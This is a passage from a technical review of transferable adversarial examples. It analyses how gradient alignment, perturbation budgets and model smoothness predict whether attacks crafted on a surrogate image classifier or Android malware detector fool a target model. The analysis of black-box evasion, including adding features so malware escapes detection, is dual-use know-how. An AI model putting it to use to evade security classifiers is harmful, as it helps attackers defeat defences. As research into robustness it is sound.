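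The noise results allow another estimate, this time for the same 100 photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the fact that for a flat boundary, the error rate in Gaussian noise fixes the distance to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary matters, and that part follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ as the noise on a single pixel. If noise causes errors at a rate μ, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is

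distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They compared this with the nearest errors that an attack could find on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images were close to the prediction.

Noise with a standard deviation of about 23.6 made ResNet-152 misclassify 17% of its inputs. A normal variable is more than 0.96 standard deviations above its mean 17% of the time, so by the formula the boundary is 0.96 × 23.6 = 22.6 away. Dividing by √150,528 gives a distortion of 0.058, about a twentieth of 1.25. The table shows the same calculation with each network as the target, and the result divided by that network's cosines with the other four.

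| Target | Accuracy in noise | Estimated white-box budget | Predicted transfer budget | Accuracy under small attacks (1.2 to 1.6) | Accuracy under one-step attacks (about 23.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 83% | 0.058 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 84% to 94% | 19% to 25% |
| ResNet-101 | 86% | 0.064 | 1.6 to 6.4 | 86% to 97% | 13% to 25% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 0.048 | 1.6 to 4.8 | 87% to 98% | 11% to 17% |
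| VGG-16 | 74% | 0.038 | 1.9 | 91% to 95% | 19% to 25% |
| GoogLeNet | 67% | 0.026 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 84% to 100% | 7% to 14% |

With these estimates, the rule predicts the overall pattern correctly. Every predicted transfer budget is well below 23, and all but one are above the distortion of the small attack. The exception is the attack from VGG-16 on GoogLeNet, which had a distortion of 1.55 and a predicted budget of only 1.3. It fooled GoogLeNet on 16% of the photographs, tied for the highest success rate of any small attack.

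The pattern doesn't depend on the exact estimates. If all five networks had the same white-box budget, the transfer budgets would be larger than the small attacks and smaller than the large ones for any value between about 0.05 and 0.23. DeepFool's figure of 0.25 is just outside that range.

The white-box budget also helps explain why transfer isn't symmetric. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the one-step attack from ResNet-152 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 12%, while the attack from GoogLeNet reduced ResNet-152's to 25%. GoogLeNet's estimated white-box budget is less than half of ResNet-152's, so the same progress along the gradient lowers its accuracy more. VGG-16 fits this explanation less well, because it is less robust to noise than the ResNets but no easier to fool by transfer. With only 100 photographs, though, a difference of a few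 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

These figures are averages, which can hide differences between photographs. An average cosine of 0.02 could mean 0.02 on every photograph, or 0.04 on half of them and zero on the rest. In the second case, a linear target would keep its label on half of the photographs at any budget, so the high success rates suggest that the alignment was positive on most of them. Two effects also make the budget estimated from noise too small for a typical photograph. A few photographs very close to a boundary can cause most of the errors, and noise can cross the boundary of any of 999 wrong classes, while the formula assumes only one. GoogLeNet's results show the second effect, since its error rate rose to 64% in the strongest noise and a single flat boundary could not produce more than 50%.

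Alignment at the original image may also be a poor predictor of the attack's outcome for that image. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies attacks that randomly resize the image at each step. It reports that alignment at the original image was not associated with whether resizing changed the outcome for that image in any of eight surrogate–target pairs. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps was weakly associated with this change in all eight.

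A distortion of 23 also makes it harder to assume that the target is linear. The one-step attacks failed on 4 or 5 of the 100 photographs even against the ResNets that supplied the gradient, although a distortion of about 1.25 was enough to fool those networks on every photograph. This could not happen if the networks were linear. When Liu and colleagues moved one photograph progressively further along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction changed from right to wrong and back several times. For another photograph, moving in the opposite direction should have made the networks more confident, but it led to errors much sooner than moving in a random direction did.

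The gradient at a single point may therefore understate how much two networks agree over the whole distance of an attack. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of an image raised its cosine similarity with the target's gradient, which suggests that part of each gradient is local noise that the other model doesn't share.

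So the tiny cosines don't refute the rule, which predicts roughly the right sizes. A proper test would measure the white-box budget, the cosine and the transfer budget for each image.

### How many perpendicular directions can fool the same target

Gradients can be almost perpendicular to one another and still all work against the same target. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove a lemma about how many mutually perpendicular directions can partly align with the same gradient. At most 1/α² of them can each have a cosine of at least α with it, and never more than the number of dimensions.

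The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between a vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If there are k directions and each contributes at least α², then kα² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/α². k can reach this limit when 1/α² is a whole number no larger than the number of dimensions. For example, the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four pixel axes, and 1/0.5² is 4.

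In an image with 150,528 values, up to 2,500 surrogates could have mutually perpendicular gradients that each have a cosine of 0.02 with the same target's gradient. If that target were linear, a perturbation along any of these gradients would fool it at just over fifty times the white-box budget.

To apply the lemma to an attack, suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss by γ with a budget of ε. The cosine they need is

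α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The main text of the paper prints this fraction upside down, which would give a cosine of 1 or more for every attack that can succeed. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up that shares some authors, prints it correctly. If the margin replaces γ, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that change the target's decision is the square of the ratio of the attacker's budget to the white-box budget. An attacker with twice the white-box budget has 4 such directions, and one with ten times has 100.

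The follow-up also extends the construction to ℓ∞ limits. It divides the pixels at random into four equal blocks and forms four perturbations, each the sign of the gradient with a different block reversed. Any two agree on exactly half of the pixels, so they are perpendicular. Each one helps the attack in three blocks and hurts it in one, so on average it achieves half of the white-box rise, which is again 1/√4.

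Tramèr and colleagues used the ℓ2 construction on MNIST to count how many directions fooled a source model and how many of those also fooled a target. They built perpendicular perturbations of length up to 5 from the source model's gradient. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source and 24.87 transferred. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. Random mixtures of the directions usually worked too, and in the fully connected case they fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For a detector of Android malware, where a direction was a set of at most ten features to change, an average of 42 directions fooled the source and 22 transferred.

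*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports more than 50 perpendicular directions for 30% of the ImageNet images it tested on the Inception v3 network, with the search capped at 100 directions.

Tramèr and colleagues correctly argue that the more directions fool each model, the more likely the two sets are to overlap, but the numbers of dimensions alone can't explain the overlap. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost certainly have no direction in common. A random direction would also be a poor attack, because its cosine with the target's gradient is typically 0.036, while the 44 directions need about 0.15 each. For more than half of the source's directions to work on the target, the two models must have learned something similar. This doesn't always happen. Tramèr and colleagues also construct an artificial dataset on which attacks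 fail to transfer between two vulnerable models.

### How far apart are the two models' boundaries?

The transfer budget can also be measured directly, without assuming that either model is linear. Tramèr and colleagues moved MNIST test images along an adversarial direction computed on one model and recorded where each of two models changed its label. The transfer budget is the distance to the target's boundary along that direction.

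For a pair of neural networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. Crossing both boundaries therefore takes a distance of 1.96, about 20% more than fooling the source alone. If the networks were linear and had the same white-box budget, this would correspond to a cosine of about 0.84, far above anything Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet. When the target had been through adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, the gap grew to 0.63 and the total to 2.27, still less than half of the attack's budget of 5.

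The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to gradients, such as toward the nearest test image of a different class or toward a random input. Liu and colleagues plotted a plane through one ImageNet photograph and found that the five networks' regions for the correct label had nearly the same outline. Similar boundaries could help large attacks transfer even where the gradients at the original image are poorly aligned. However, the gaps between boundaries in adversarial directions were much larger when the source was a support vector machine, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to how their implementation handled multiple classes.

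These distances allow a rough check on the lemma. A budget of 5 is about three times the distance of 1.64, so the lemma predicts about 9 perpendicular directions, but the measured average was 44. The two experiments used slightly different networks, but averaging probably explains more of the gap. The number of directions grows with the square of the ratio of budget to distance, so the most vulnerable images, some of which had more than 200 directions, pull the average up.

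### Why the chosen label rarely transfers

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as it crosses any decision boundary, whereas a targeted attack has to raise the chosen class's score above that of every other class, including the correct one.

Suppose the target gives the correct class a score of 5, the runner-up 4 and the attacker's chosen class 1, and that the gradient of each class's gap to the correct class has length 1. The perturbation has a cosine of 0.04 with the direction that favors the chosen class over the correct one, and a cosine of 0.02 with the direction that favors the runner-up over the correct one. On a linear target, the runner-up overtakes the correct class at a budget of 1/0.02 = 50. The chosen class ties the correct class at 4/0.04 = 100, but by then the runner-up is ahead of both, and the chosen class takes the lead only at 150. The perturbation therefore needs three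 times the budget to produce the chosen class as to cause any error, even though it is twice as well aligned with the direction for the chosen class as with the one for the runner-up. If the two cosines were equal, the chosen class would not win at any budget.

Liu and colleagues chose labels whose meaning was far from the correct one, which probably put most of them far down the target's ranking. Many-step targeted attacks with a distortion of about 23 produced the chosen label every time on the network used to compute them, but at most 4% of the time on other networks. Raising the distortion to about 31 increased that maximum only to 5%. The perturbations still caused errors on the other networks, but pushed them toward wrong labels other than the chosen one.

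One-step targeted attacks produced the chosen label about 1% of the time even on the network that supplied the gradient. In the plane that Liu and colleagues plotted, each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) uses the same evidence to explain why targeted attacks are difficult, saying that the models agree on the boundary around the original class but have very different regions for the other classes.

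When an untargeted attack made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, far more often than if each had picked at random from the 999 wrong labels. The most likely reason is that the networks partly agree on which classes are nearest to a given image. This agreement helps untargeted attacks but not attacks that aim for a distant class.

Attacking several surrogates at once helps a good deal. Suppose four surrogates have mutually perpendicular gradients, and each has a cosine of 0.02 with the target's. The sum of their unit gradients has a cosine of 0.04 with the target's, because their components along the target's gradient add up, while the total length grows only as the square root of the number of surrogates. Liu and colleagues ran many-step targeted attacks on four of their five networks at a time, with a distortion of about 30, and tested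 them on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label 11% of the time when it was GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16, and 38% to 46% for the ResNets.

The doubled cosine explains only part of this. It should have halved the distortion that untargeted one-step attacks needed. In the experiment, attacks on four networks with a distortion of 17 reduced the fifth network's accuracy to between 19% and 23%, a slightly weaker result than single surrogates achieved with a distortion of 23.5. One-step targeted attacks on four networks still produced the chosen label on the fifth at most 1% of the time. Targeted transfer improved greatly only when the attack took many steps and recomputed the gradients along the way, which a calculation using the gradients at the original image cannot account for.

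## Do gradient size and alignment predict transfer in experiments?

On small models with two classes, gradient size and alignment predict transfer well. Researchers have also trained pairs of networks to have parallel or perpendicular gradients, and transfer changed in the expected direction. There is less evidence on modern image networks, and it is more mixed. Alignment can help predict which kinds of surrogate work against which kinds of target, but it is a poor predictor of which images an attack will succeed on.

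### Ten surrogates and twelve targets

Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on the handwritten 8s and 9s described earlier. They ran the experiment ten times on different splits of the data, with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5.

The experiments used six kinds of classifier. Three are linear: a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, and a ridge classifier, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares. Two are nonlinear: an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. The sixth is a random forest, which takes a vote among 30 decision trees. It has no useful gradient, so it served only as a target.

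Each kind had a high-complexity and a low-complexity version with similar accuracy. The low-complexity forests had limited tree depth. The other low-complexity classifiers used stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights and so produces a smoother function.

The table gives the results at a budget of 1, with the high-complexity version first in each cell. Without an attack, the classifiers misclassified 1% to 3% of the test images.

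| Classifier | Its error under white-box attack | Average error of the 12 targets when it is the surrogate | R between two copies trained on different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% / 19% | 12% / 23% | 0.14 / 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 89% / 60% | 14% / 18% | 0.25 / 0.51 |
| Ridge | 100% / 83% | 12% / 16% | 0.18 / 0.47 |
| RBF SVM | 17% / 10% | 19% / 22% | 0.67 / 0.87 |
| Neural network | 31% / 21% | 19% / 21% | 0.65 / 0.80 |

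These errors are shares of all the test images, including those that the target misclassified before the attack.

### Gradient size and the vulnerability of the target

For all five differentiable kinds of classifier, the low-complexity version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Changing one digit enough to evade the linear SVM took a perturbation of length 1.7 for the low-complexity version and 0.45 for the high-complexity version.

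Demontis and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for all five comparisons, using a binomial test that counts how many of the ten repetitions went each way. With ten repetitions, a p-value that low means that all ten went the same way. The test shows that the direction is consistent but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The repetitions also share most of their data, because MNIST has fewer than 14,000 8s and 9s and each repetition uses 12,800 of them for training and testing.

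The pattern does not hold across different kinds of classifier. High-complexity logistic regression had the largest gradients, but the high-complexity SVM and ridge classifiers were easier to fool. With the loss used here, −y f(x), S grows in proportion to the scale of the scores, which depends on the learning algorithm. Ridge pulls the scores toward +1 and −1, while the training loss of logistic regression keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified images move further from zero. A classifier with large gradients may therefore also have large margins, which an attack has to overcome.

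Regularization also shrinks the scores, so part of the fall in S within each kind could be due to rescaling. But the error under attack fell too, and rescaling can't change that. The experiment therefore shows that stronger regularization reduces both gradient size and vulnerability, but not that S alone can predict how vulnerable a model is.

### Alignment and the success of the attack

Across the 100 pairs of differentiable surrogates and targets, the correlation between R and the similarity of the transfer and white-box perturbations was 0.99 at a budget of 5. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because perturbations follow gradients. Six of the ten models are linear, and a linear model has the same gradient direction everywhere, so the two measures would be nearly identical for 36 of the pairs if pixel values had no limits.

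The more informative result is the correlation between R and the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under a white-box attack. At a budget of 1, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 and the Kendall rank correlation was 0.72. The p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰, but they probably overstate the evidence because the 100 pairs come from only ten surrogates and ten targets.

Dividing by the white-box error removes most of the effect of the target's own vulnerability. For example, attacks from the low-complexity linear SVM caused 28% errors on the high-complexity one, while attacks in the other direction caused only 5%, because the high-complexity SVM was much easier to fool. R was similar in both directions, at 0.32 and 0.35, and so were the ratios, at 0.29 and 0.26.

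The formula, however, predicts the ratio of the losses, and the ratio of the errors is an imperfect substitute. For a linear target without pixel limits, the loss ratio equals R at every budget. For the attack with an R of 0.32, the error ratio rose from 0.29 at a budget of 1 to 0.80 at 2 and 1.00 at 5. Once both attacks fool the target on every image, the error ratio is 1 whether the surrogate is good or mediocre.

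The budget rule from the previous section gives a sharper test. On a linear target, a transfer attack with budget ε lowers the margin as much as a white-box attack with budget εR. The target's error should therefore depend only on εR, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues' published results for the high-complexity linear SVM fit this prediction closely.

| Surrogate | R | ε | εR | Target's error |
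|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, high complexity | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Linear SVM, high complexity | 0.14 | 2 | 0.28 | 27% |
| RBF SVM, low complexity | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Linear SVM, low complexity | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Logistic regression, high complexity | 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Ridge, high complexity | 0.12 | 5 | 0.60 | 71% |
| RBF SVM, low complexity | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 76% |
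| Linear SVM, low complexity | 0.32 | 2 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Linear SVM, high complexity | 0.14 | 5 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Logistic regression, high complexity | 0.18 | 5 | 0.90 | 94% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 96% |

An attack from a badly aligned surrogate with a large budget does about as much damage as one from a well-aligned surrogate with a small budget, as long as εR is the same.

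This mostly works for the low-complexity neural network too, even though it isn't linear. Four combinations of surrogate and budget have an εR of about 1.6 against it, and all four caused error rates of 58% to 60%. The worst mismatch involves the high-complexity ridge surrogate, which caused a 50% error rate at an εR of 1.2, while low-complexity logistic regression caused 35% at 1.16.

### Loss variability and the choice of surrogate

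The third quantity that Demontis and colleagues measured, the loss variability V, describes the surrogate. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at an input when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of data:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]²

where the averages are over training sets. Suppose that four retrained surrogates give losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 on an image. V is then 0.0025. If the losses were 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the average would still be 0.25, but V would be 0.0425, or 17 times as large.

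V assumes that an attack moves the input to a peak of the surrogate's loss. If the peaks move whenever the training sample changes, the target probably has no peak in the same place. Like S, V can be meaningfully compared only between classifiers of the same kind, because multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies V by 100.

The low-complexity version had lower V and was the better surrogate for all five kinds, again with p-values below 0.01. The averages in the first table understate the difference because they include the two forests, which misclassified about half of the adversarial examples from nearly every surrogate. Without the forests, the high-complexity linear SVM caused an average error of 5% as a surrogate, and the low-complexity one caused 17%.

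V doesn't appear in the formula εSR, so to first order it can matter only through R, and the last column of the first table suggests how. Two high-complexity linear SVMs with identical settings had a cosine of only 0.14 when trained on different images, while two low-complexity ones had 0.88. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part all the models share and a part that depends on the training sample, and that the sample-dependent parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between two SVMs of the same complexity is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length, which is 14% for the high-complexity SVMs and 88% for the low-complexity ones. The cosine between a high- and a low-complexity SVM should then be √(0.14 × 0.88) = 0.35, and the measured values were 0.32 and 0.35.

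The same calculation is accurate to within about 0.04 for the other four kinds, but it is less accurate for some pairs of different kinds. For high-complexity ridge and the low-complexity linear SVM, it gives 0.40, but the measured value was 0.26, so those two classifiers probably differ in more than sampling noise.

If this picture is right, a surrogate with less sampling noise should align better with every target. Consistent with this, replacing the high-complexity linear SVM with the low-complexity one multiplied the alignment R by 2.0 to 2.6 for each of the ten differentiable targets.

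Less training data didn't always make a surrogate worse. At a budget of 2, training on a fifth of the images instead of the full set lowered the average error caused by the low-complexity linear SVM from 69% to 64%, but raised the error caused by the high-complexity one from 22% to 41%. An SVM's complexity setting weighs the total training error against the size of the weights, so the same setting probably regularizes more strongly with fewer images.

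### Android malware and random forests

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. They kept 5,000 of roughly a million binary features, each recording whether an app has some property, such as a permission. They attacked 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each, but never removed any, because removal could stop the malware from working. They measured the evasion rate, the share of malicious apps that the target classified as legitimate when its threshold was set to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps.

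Low-complexity targets were again less vulnerable and low-complexity surrogates again transferred better, with p-values of at most 0.02. But at a budget of 5 features, the correlation between R and the ratio of evasion rates was only 0.69, and the rank correlation was only 0.48.

One likely reason is that the attack has an ℓ1 limit, and the cosine is not the right ratio for that norm. Another is that the targets missed 5% to 13% of the malware without any attack. The low-complexity RBF SVM missed 8%, and a white-box attack with 5 features raised this only to 17%. Under an attack from the high-complexity ridge surrogate it missed 7%, so the attack had no success, as one would expect from an R of 0.04. Yet the ratio of the two attacks' error rates is 0.07/0.17, or 0.41, which looks like fairly successful transfer. Subtracting the errors made without an attack would have avoided this.

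The attacks affected the random forests much more on the digits than on the malware. On the digits, attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1 raised the forests' error from 2% to between 43% and 54%, whichever surrogate was used. On the malware, the evasion rate was 5% before the attack and between 2% and 15% even with 30 added features.

The forests' errors come from how trees choose their thresholds. A tree splits the data by comparing one feature with a threshold taken from the training set. If a pixel is nearly always black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can be very close to black. In one tree, a brightness above 0.002 at one pixel led to the label 8, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. The errors near 50% suggest that the forests gave most of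 the perturbed images the same label.

The ℓ1 attack changes at most 30 of the 5,000 features, so it is unlikely to affect enough trees to change the vote. Gradient alignment cannot explain either result, because the forests have no gradient.

### Changing alignment on purpose

Correlations between R and transfer don't show what causes transfer. Regularization changes the size of a model's gradients, their stability and the smoothness of its loss together, and any of these could improve transfer. To separate these effects, researchers have to change the alignment while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

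In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) tested whether gradient alignment predicts transfer, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They placed autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their input and may remove adversarial noise, at up to three points in a LeNet. They then attacked the version with all three switched on and tested the resulting examples on six versions with only one or two. The correlation between transfer and the cosine similarity between the two versions' gradients was 0.99 or higher for each of three attacks.

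That correlation comes from six points in two clusters. The three versions with an autoencoder at the input had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77 with the attacked version, and the strongest attack transferred to them 78% to 96% of the time. The three without one had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25, and that attack transferred to them less than 1% of the time. Two clusters this far apart produce a high correlation whatever the relationship within each cluster. The input autoencoder could also have affected transfer in ways other than through gradient alignment.

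The second experiment is more convincing. Adam and colleagues trained 16 pairs of LeNets, adding a term to the training objective that pushed the two networks' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. They then attacked the networks with the iterated fast gradient sign method. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

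Because the experimenters set the alignment themselves here, the difference can't come from some property of the models that produced both good alignment and good transfer. A correlation between existing models can't rule that out.

A weakness of this experiment is that the extra training term may have changed more than the angle between the gradients. In another experiment, Adam and colleagues found that attacks on LeNet succeed more often when its gradients are larger, and they warn that gradient size can confound comparisons like this one. Networks trained to have parallel gradients may also have become very similar in other ways.

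The attack was also unusually strong, with a budget of 1.0 per pixel. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, as the usual budget of 0.3 suggests, the attack could change each pixel to any value. With changes this large, perpendicular gradients at the original image no longer guarantee that an attack will fail to transfer, which may be why 17% still transferred.

The two medians are for what the paper calls relevant transfer, a term it uses elsewhere for attacks that would also get past a detector that compares the two models' predictions. The plain transfer rate was therefore probably higher, at least for the perpendicular pairs.

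### Tests on modern image models

The experiments so far used small images or simple features, and most of the cosines were far larger than the 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues found between ImageNet networks. Few studies have measured alignment and transfer together on large networks.

*RobustBlack* (2024) measures the cosine similarity between the gradients of each surrogate-target pair it tests, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Some of the models were robust, meaning adversarially trained, and the rest were standard. Robust targets were better aligned with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the architectures were very different.

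Transfer followed the same pattern. With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, switching from a standard surrogate to a robust one of the same architecture raised one transfer attack's success rate against a robust Swin-L network from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against a standard ResNet-50, the same switch lowered the success rate from 49% to 18%. These results support using alignment to choose between robust and standard surrogates. But *RobustBlack* doesn't test whether the cosine predicts transfer within either group, and robust and standard models differ in many other ways.

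Attacks can transfer poorly even between networks with the same architecture, so a shared architecture is not a reliable substitute for measuring gradient alignment. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports attacks between a standard and a robust ResNet-50, also with a budget of 4/255. A common iterative attack fooled the robust network on 0.4% of images when crafted on the standard network, compared with 32.2% for the white-box attack. Attacks crafted on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Among four robust networks with different architectures, transfer attacks succeeded 10% to 32% as often as white-box attacks on the same target.

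The same paper objects to using the mean cosine for robust models. Most of their gradient entries are close to zero, and the paper argues that the cosine treats every pixel as if it mattered. It proposes replacing each entry with +1, −1 or 0, depending on its sign and whether its size exceeds a threshold, and then taking the cosine. The objection seems weak, because entries close to zero contribute almost nothing to a cosine. A better reason for the new measure is that the attacks have an ℓ∞ limit, so they use only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. However, the fixed threshold is a problem, because the size of a gradient also depends on the model's confidence.

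Other kinds of similarity may predict transfer less well than gradient alignment does. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the layer activations of convolutional networks instead of their gradients. It reports that attacks tended to transfer more between similar networks, but the correlation varied with the architecture and the attack.

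*The Scissors Effect* keeps the surrogate and target fixed and changes the attack, so differences between models don't affect each comparison. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, randomly resizing the image at each step raised the average success rate over four ImageNet targets from 44.0% to 58.6%, but with a robust ResNet-50 it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. These rates count all 1,000 images, including those the target would misclassify without the attack.

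In tests on 500 images, resizing slightly changed the alignment of the gradients' signs in the corresponding directions. The average change at the original image was +0.0053 for the standard surrogate and −0.0004 for three robust ones, and for most of the robust pairs it was indistinguishable from zero. The paper doesn't attribute a drop of ten points or more to such a small change.

Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps predicted transfer better. In all eight pairs tested, it rose when resizing helped the attack and fell when resizing hurt it. For individual images, however, the weak association from the previous section had a median correlation of 0.22, which explains about 5% of the variance.

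Attacks can also transfer less often within a group of models whose gradients are better aligned. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, whose connections follow a map of the fly's brain, with six convolutional networks, two in each of three sizes. The mean gradient cosine was 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. When each attack used the smallest budget that fooled its source model, 15% of attacks transferred between the fly models and 29% between the convolutional networks. With a fixed budget, however, 61% transferred between the fly models and 50% between the convolutional networks.

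Differences in budget may explain the first result, because attacks made on a source that is harder to fool have a larger budget. They can't explain why half of the attacks between the convolutional networks succeeded at a fixed budget. On a linear target, an attack with a negative cosine would fail at any budget. There were only three pairs of these networks, and many inputs could have had positive alignment even though the average was −0.08. If they didn't, the attacks must have succeeded through something that the gradient at the original input doesn't capture.

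## When does the first-order approximation fail?

The first-order estimate is reliable if the target's gradient changes little between the original image and the adversarial one. If the gradient changes a lot, an attack can transfer even when the two models' gradients at the original image are perpendicular. It can also do better than a white-box attack, which would be impossible under the linear formula.

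### How large can the error be?

The smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient can change. *TRS* defines a model as β-smooth if moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient of its loss by at most βr, for any starting point and label. A linear loss has β = 0, and a larger β means a less smooth model.

If a perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the gradient at the end of the path differs from g by at most βε, and the average difference along the way is at most half of that. Multiplying this average by the length of the path bounds the error:

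|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀg| ≤ βε²/2

Under an ℓ2 limit the estimate is ε‖g‖R, so the target's loss must rise by at least ε‖g‖R − βε²/2. This bound is positive whenever R is positive and ε is below 2‖g‖R/β.

In the three-feature example, ‖g‖ was 3, R was 0.519 and ε was 0.3, which gave an estimated rise in the loss of 0.467. If β is 2, the error is at most 0.09, so the true rise is between 0.377 and 0.557. The loss is certain to rise for any ε below 1.56. The guaranteed rise is largest at half that value, where it reaches 0.605, and then shrinks because the possible error grows with the square of ε while the estimated rise grows only in proportion to ε.

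The bound can be close to the actual error. For logistic regression, β is a quarter of the squared length of the weight vector, so the four-pixel target with weights (1, −2, 2, −1) has a β of 2.5. For the perturbation of length 0.2, the bound is 0.05 and the actual error was 0.044. Multiplying a classifier's weights by 10 multiplies β by 100, which is why the estimate was so poor for the rescaled classifier in the discussion of S. Its β is 250, so the bound on the error is 5.

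Smoothness guarantees very little when the cosine R is small, because the largest guaranteed rise is (‖g‖R)²/(2β), which is proportional to R². If R were 0.02 in the three-feature example, as it was for many pairs of ImageNet networks in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the guarantee would hold only for budgets below 0.06 and would never exceed 0.0009. The attacks on those networks may well have transferred for first-order reasons, but this kind of error bound can't show that.

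### The exact change in the loss

We can avoid the approximation by adding up the slope of the loss along the straight line from x to x + δ:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = ∫₀¹ δᵀ∇ℓ(x + tδ) dt

The first-order estimate replaces every gradient in this integral with the one at the start, where t = 0. The actual rise depends on how well the perturbation aligns with the target's gradient over the whole path, with more weight on the stretches where that gradient is large.

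The integral also works for networks with no finite β. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. When a small change to the input switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be as close as we like, but their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no β is large enough. The loss itself doesn't jump, so the integral still gives the right answer.

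Suppose an attack moves an image a distance of 0.3. The target's loss falls at a rate of 1 per unit of distance for the first 0.1, then a unit in the target network switches on and the loss rises at a rate of 2 for the remaining 0.2. The gradient alignment at the original image is negative, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is −0.3, but the loss actually rises by 0.3.

### Perpendicular gradients, almost identical losses

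Two models can have perpendicular gradients at an image and still be nearly the same function. Suppose an input has two features and the models have the losses

surrogate: ℓ̂ = 1 + x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

target: ℓ = 1 + x₁ − 0.01 sin(100x₂)

The surrogate's and target's losses never differ by more than 0.02. But at the point (0, 0), the surrogate's gradient is (1, 1) and the target's is (1, −1), so R is zero and the formula predicts that an attack will have no effect. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the attacker moves to (0.212, 0.212). The ripples in the target's loss mostly cancel along the way, and the loss rises by 0.205. A one-step white-box attack would raise it only slightly more, by 0.219.

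The error bound allows this because the ripples are so steep and narrow that β is 100, so the error can be as large as 4.5. If β had been 2, with perpendicular gradients at the start, the rise could have been at most 0.09.

*TRS* illustrates how attacks can transfer without gradient alignment, using two zigzag decision boundaries that run very close together but are perpendicular almost everywhere. An attack that crosses one will usually cross the other. Smooth boundaries can't stay close while perpendicular, because they turn slowly and soon move apart. Pushing gradients apart therefore isn't enough to prevent transfer, and networks trained with only that goal in *TRS* remained easy to fool.

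### A lower bound on transfer

*TRS* formalizes these ideas in two theorems about the probability of transfer, which is the probability that both models classify the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly. Both assume that the attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε and that the models are β-smooth, so strictly speaking neither covers ReLU networks.

The theorems use the smallest and largest cosines between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. *TRS* writes these as S̲ and S̄, but S already stands for gradient size here, so we can call them R_min and R_max. For untargeted attacks, the probability of transfer is at least

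(1 − α) − (η̂ + η) − [ε(1 + α) − ĉ(1 − α)]/(ε − c) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − c)] √(2 − 2R_min)

- α is the largest share of inputs on which the attack fails against the surrogate.
- η̂ and η are the two models' error rates on clean images.
- ĉ is how far the perturbation has to go along the surrogate's gradient to change its label, on the image where this distance is smallest.
- c is the corresponding distance for the target, on the image where it is largest.

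Both distances include an allowance of βε²/2 for curvature, which lowers ĉ and raises c, so the guarantee is weaker for a less smooth pair of models. If we collect the terms that don't involve R_min, the bound has the form C − k√(1 − R_min), so it increases with the worst-case cosine.

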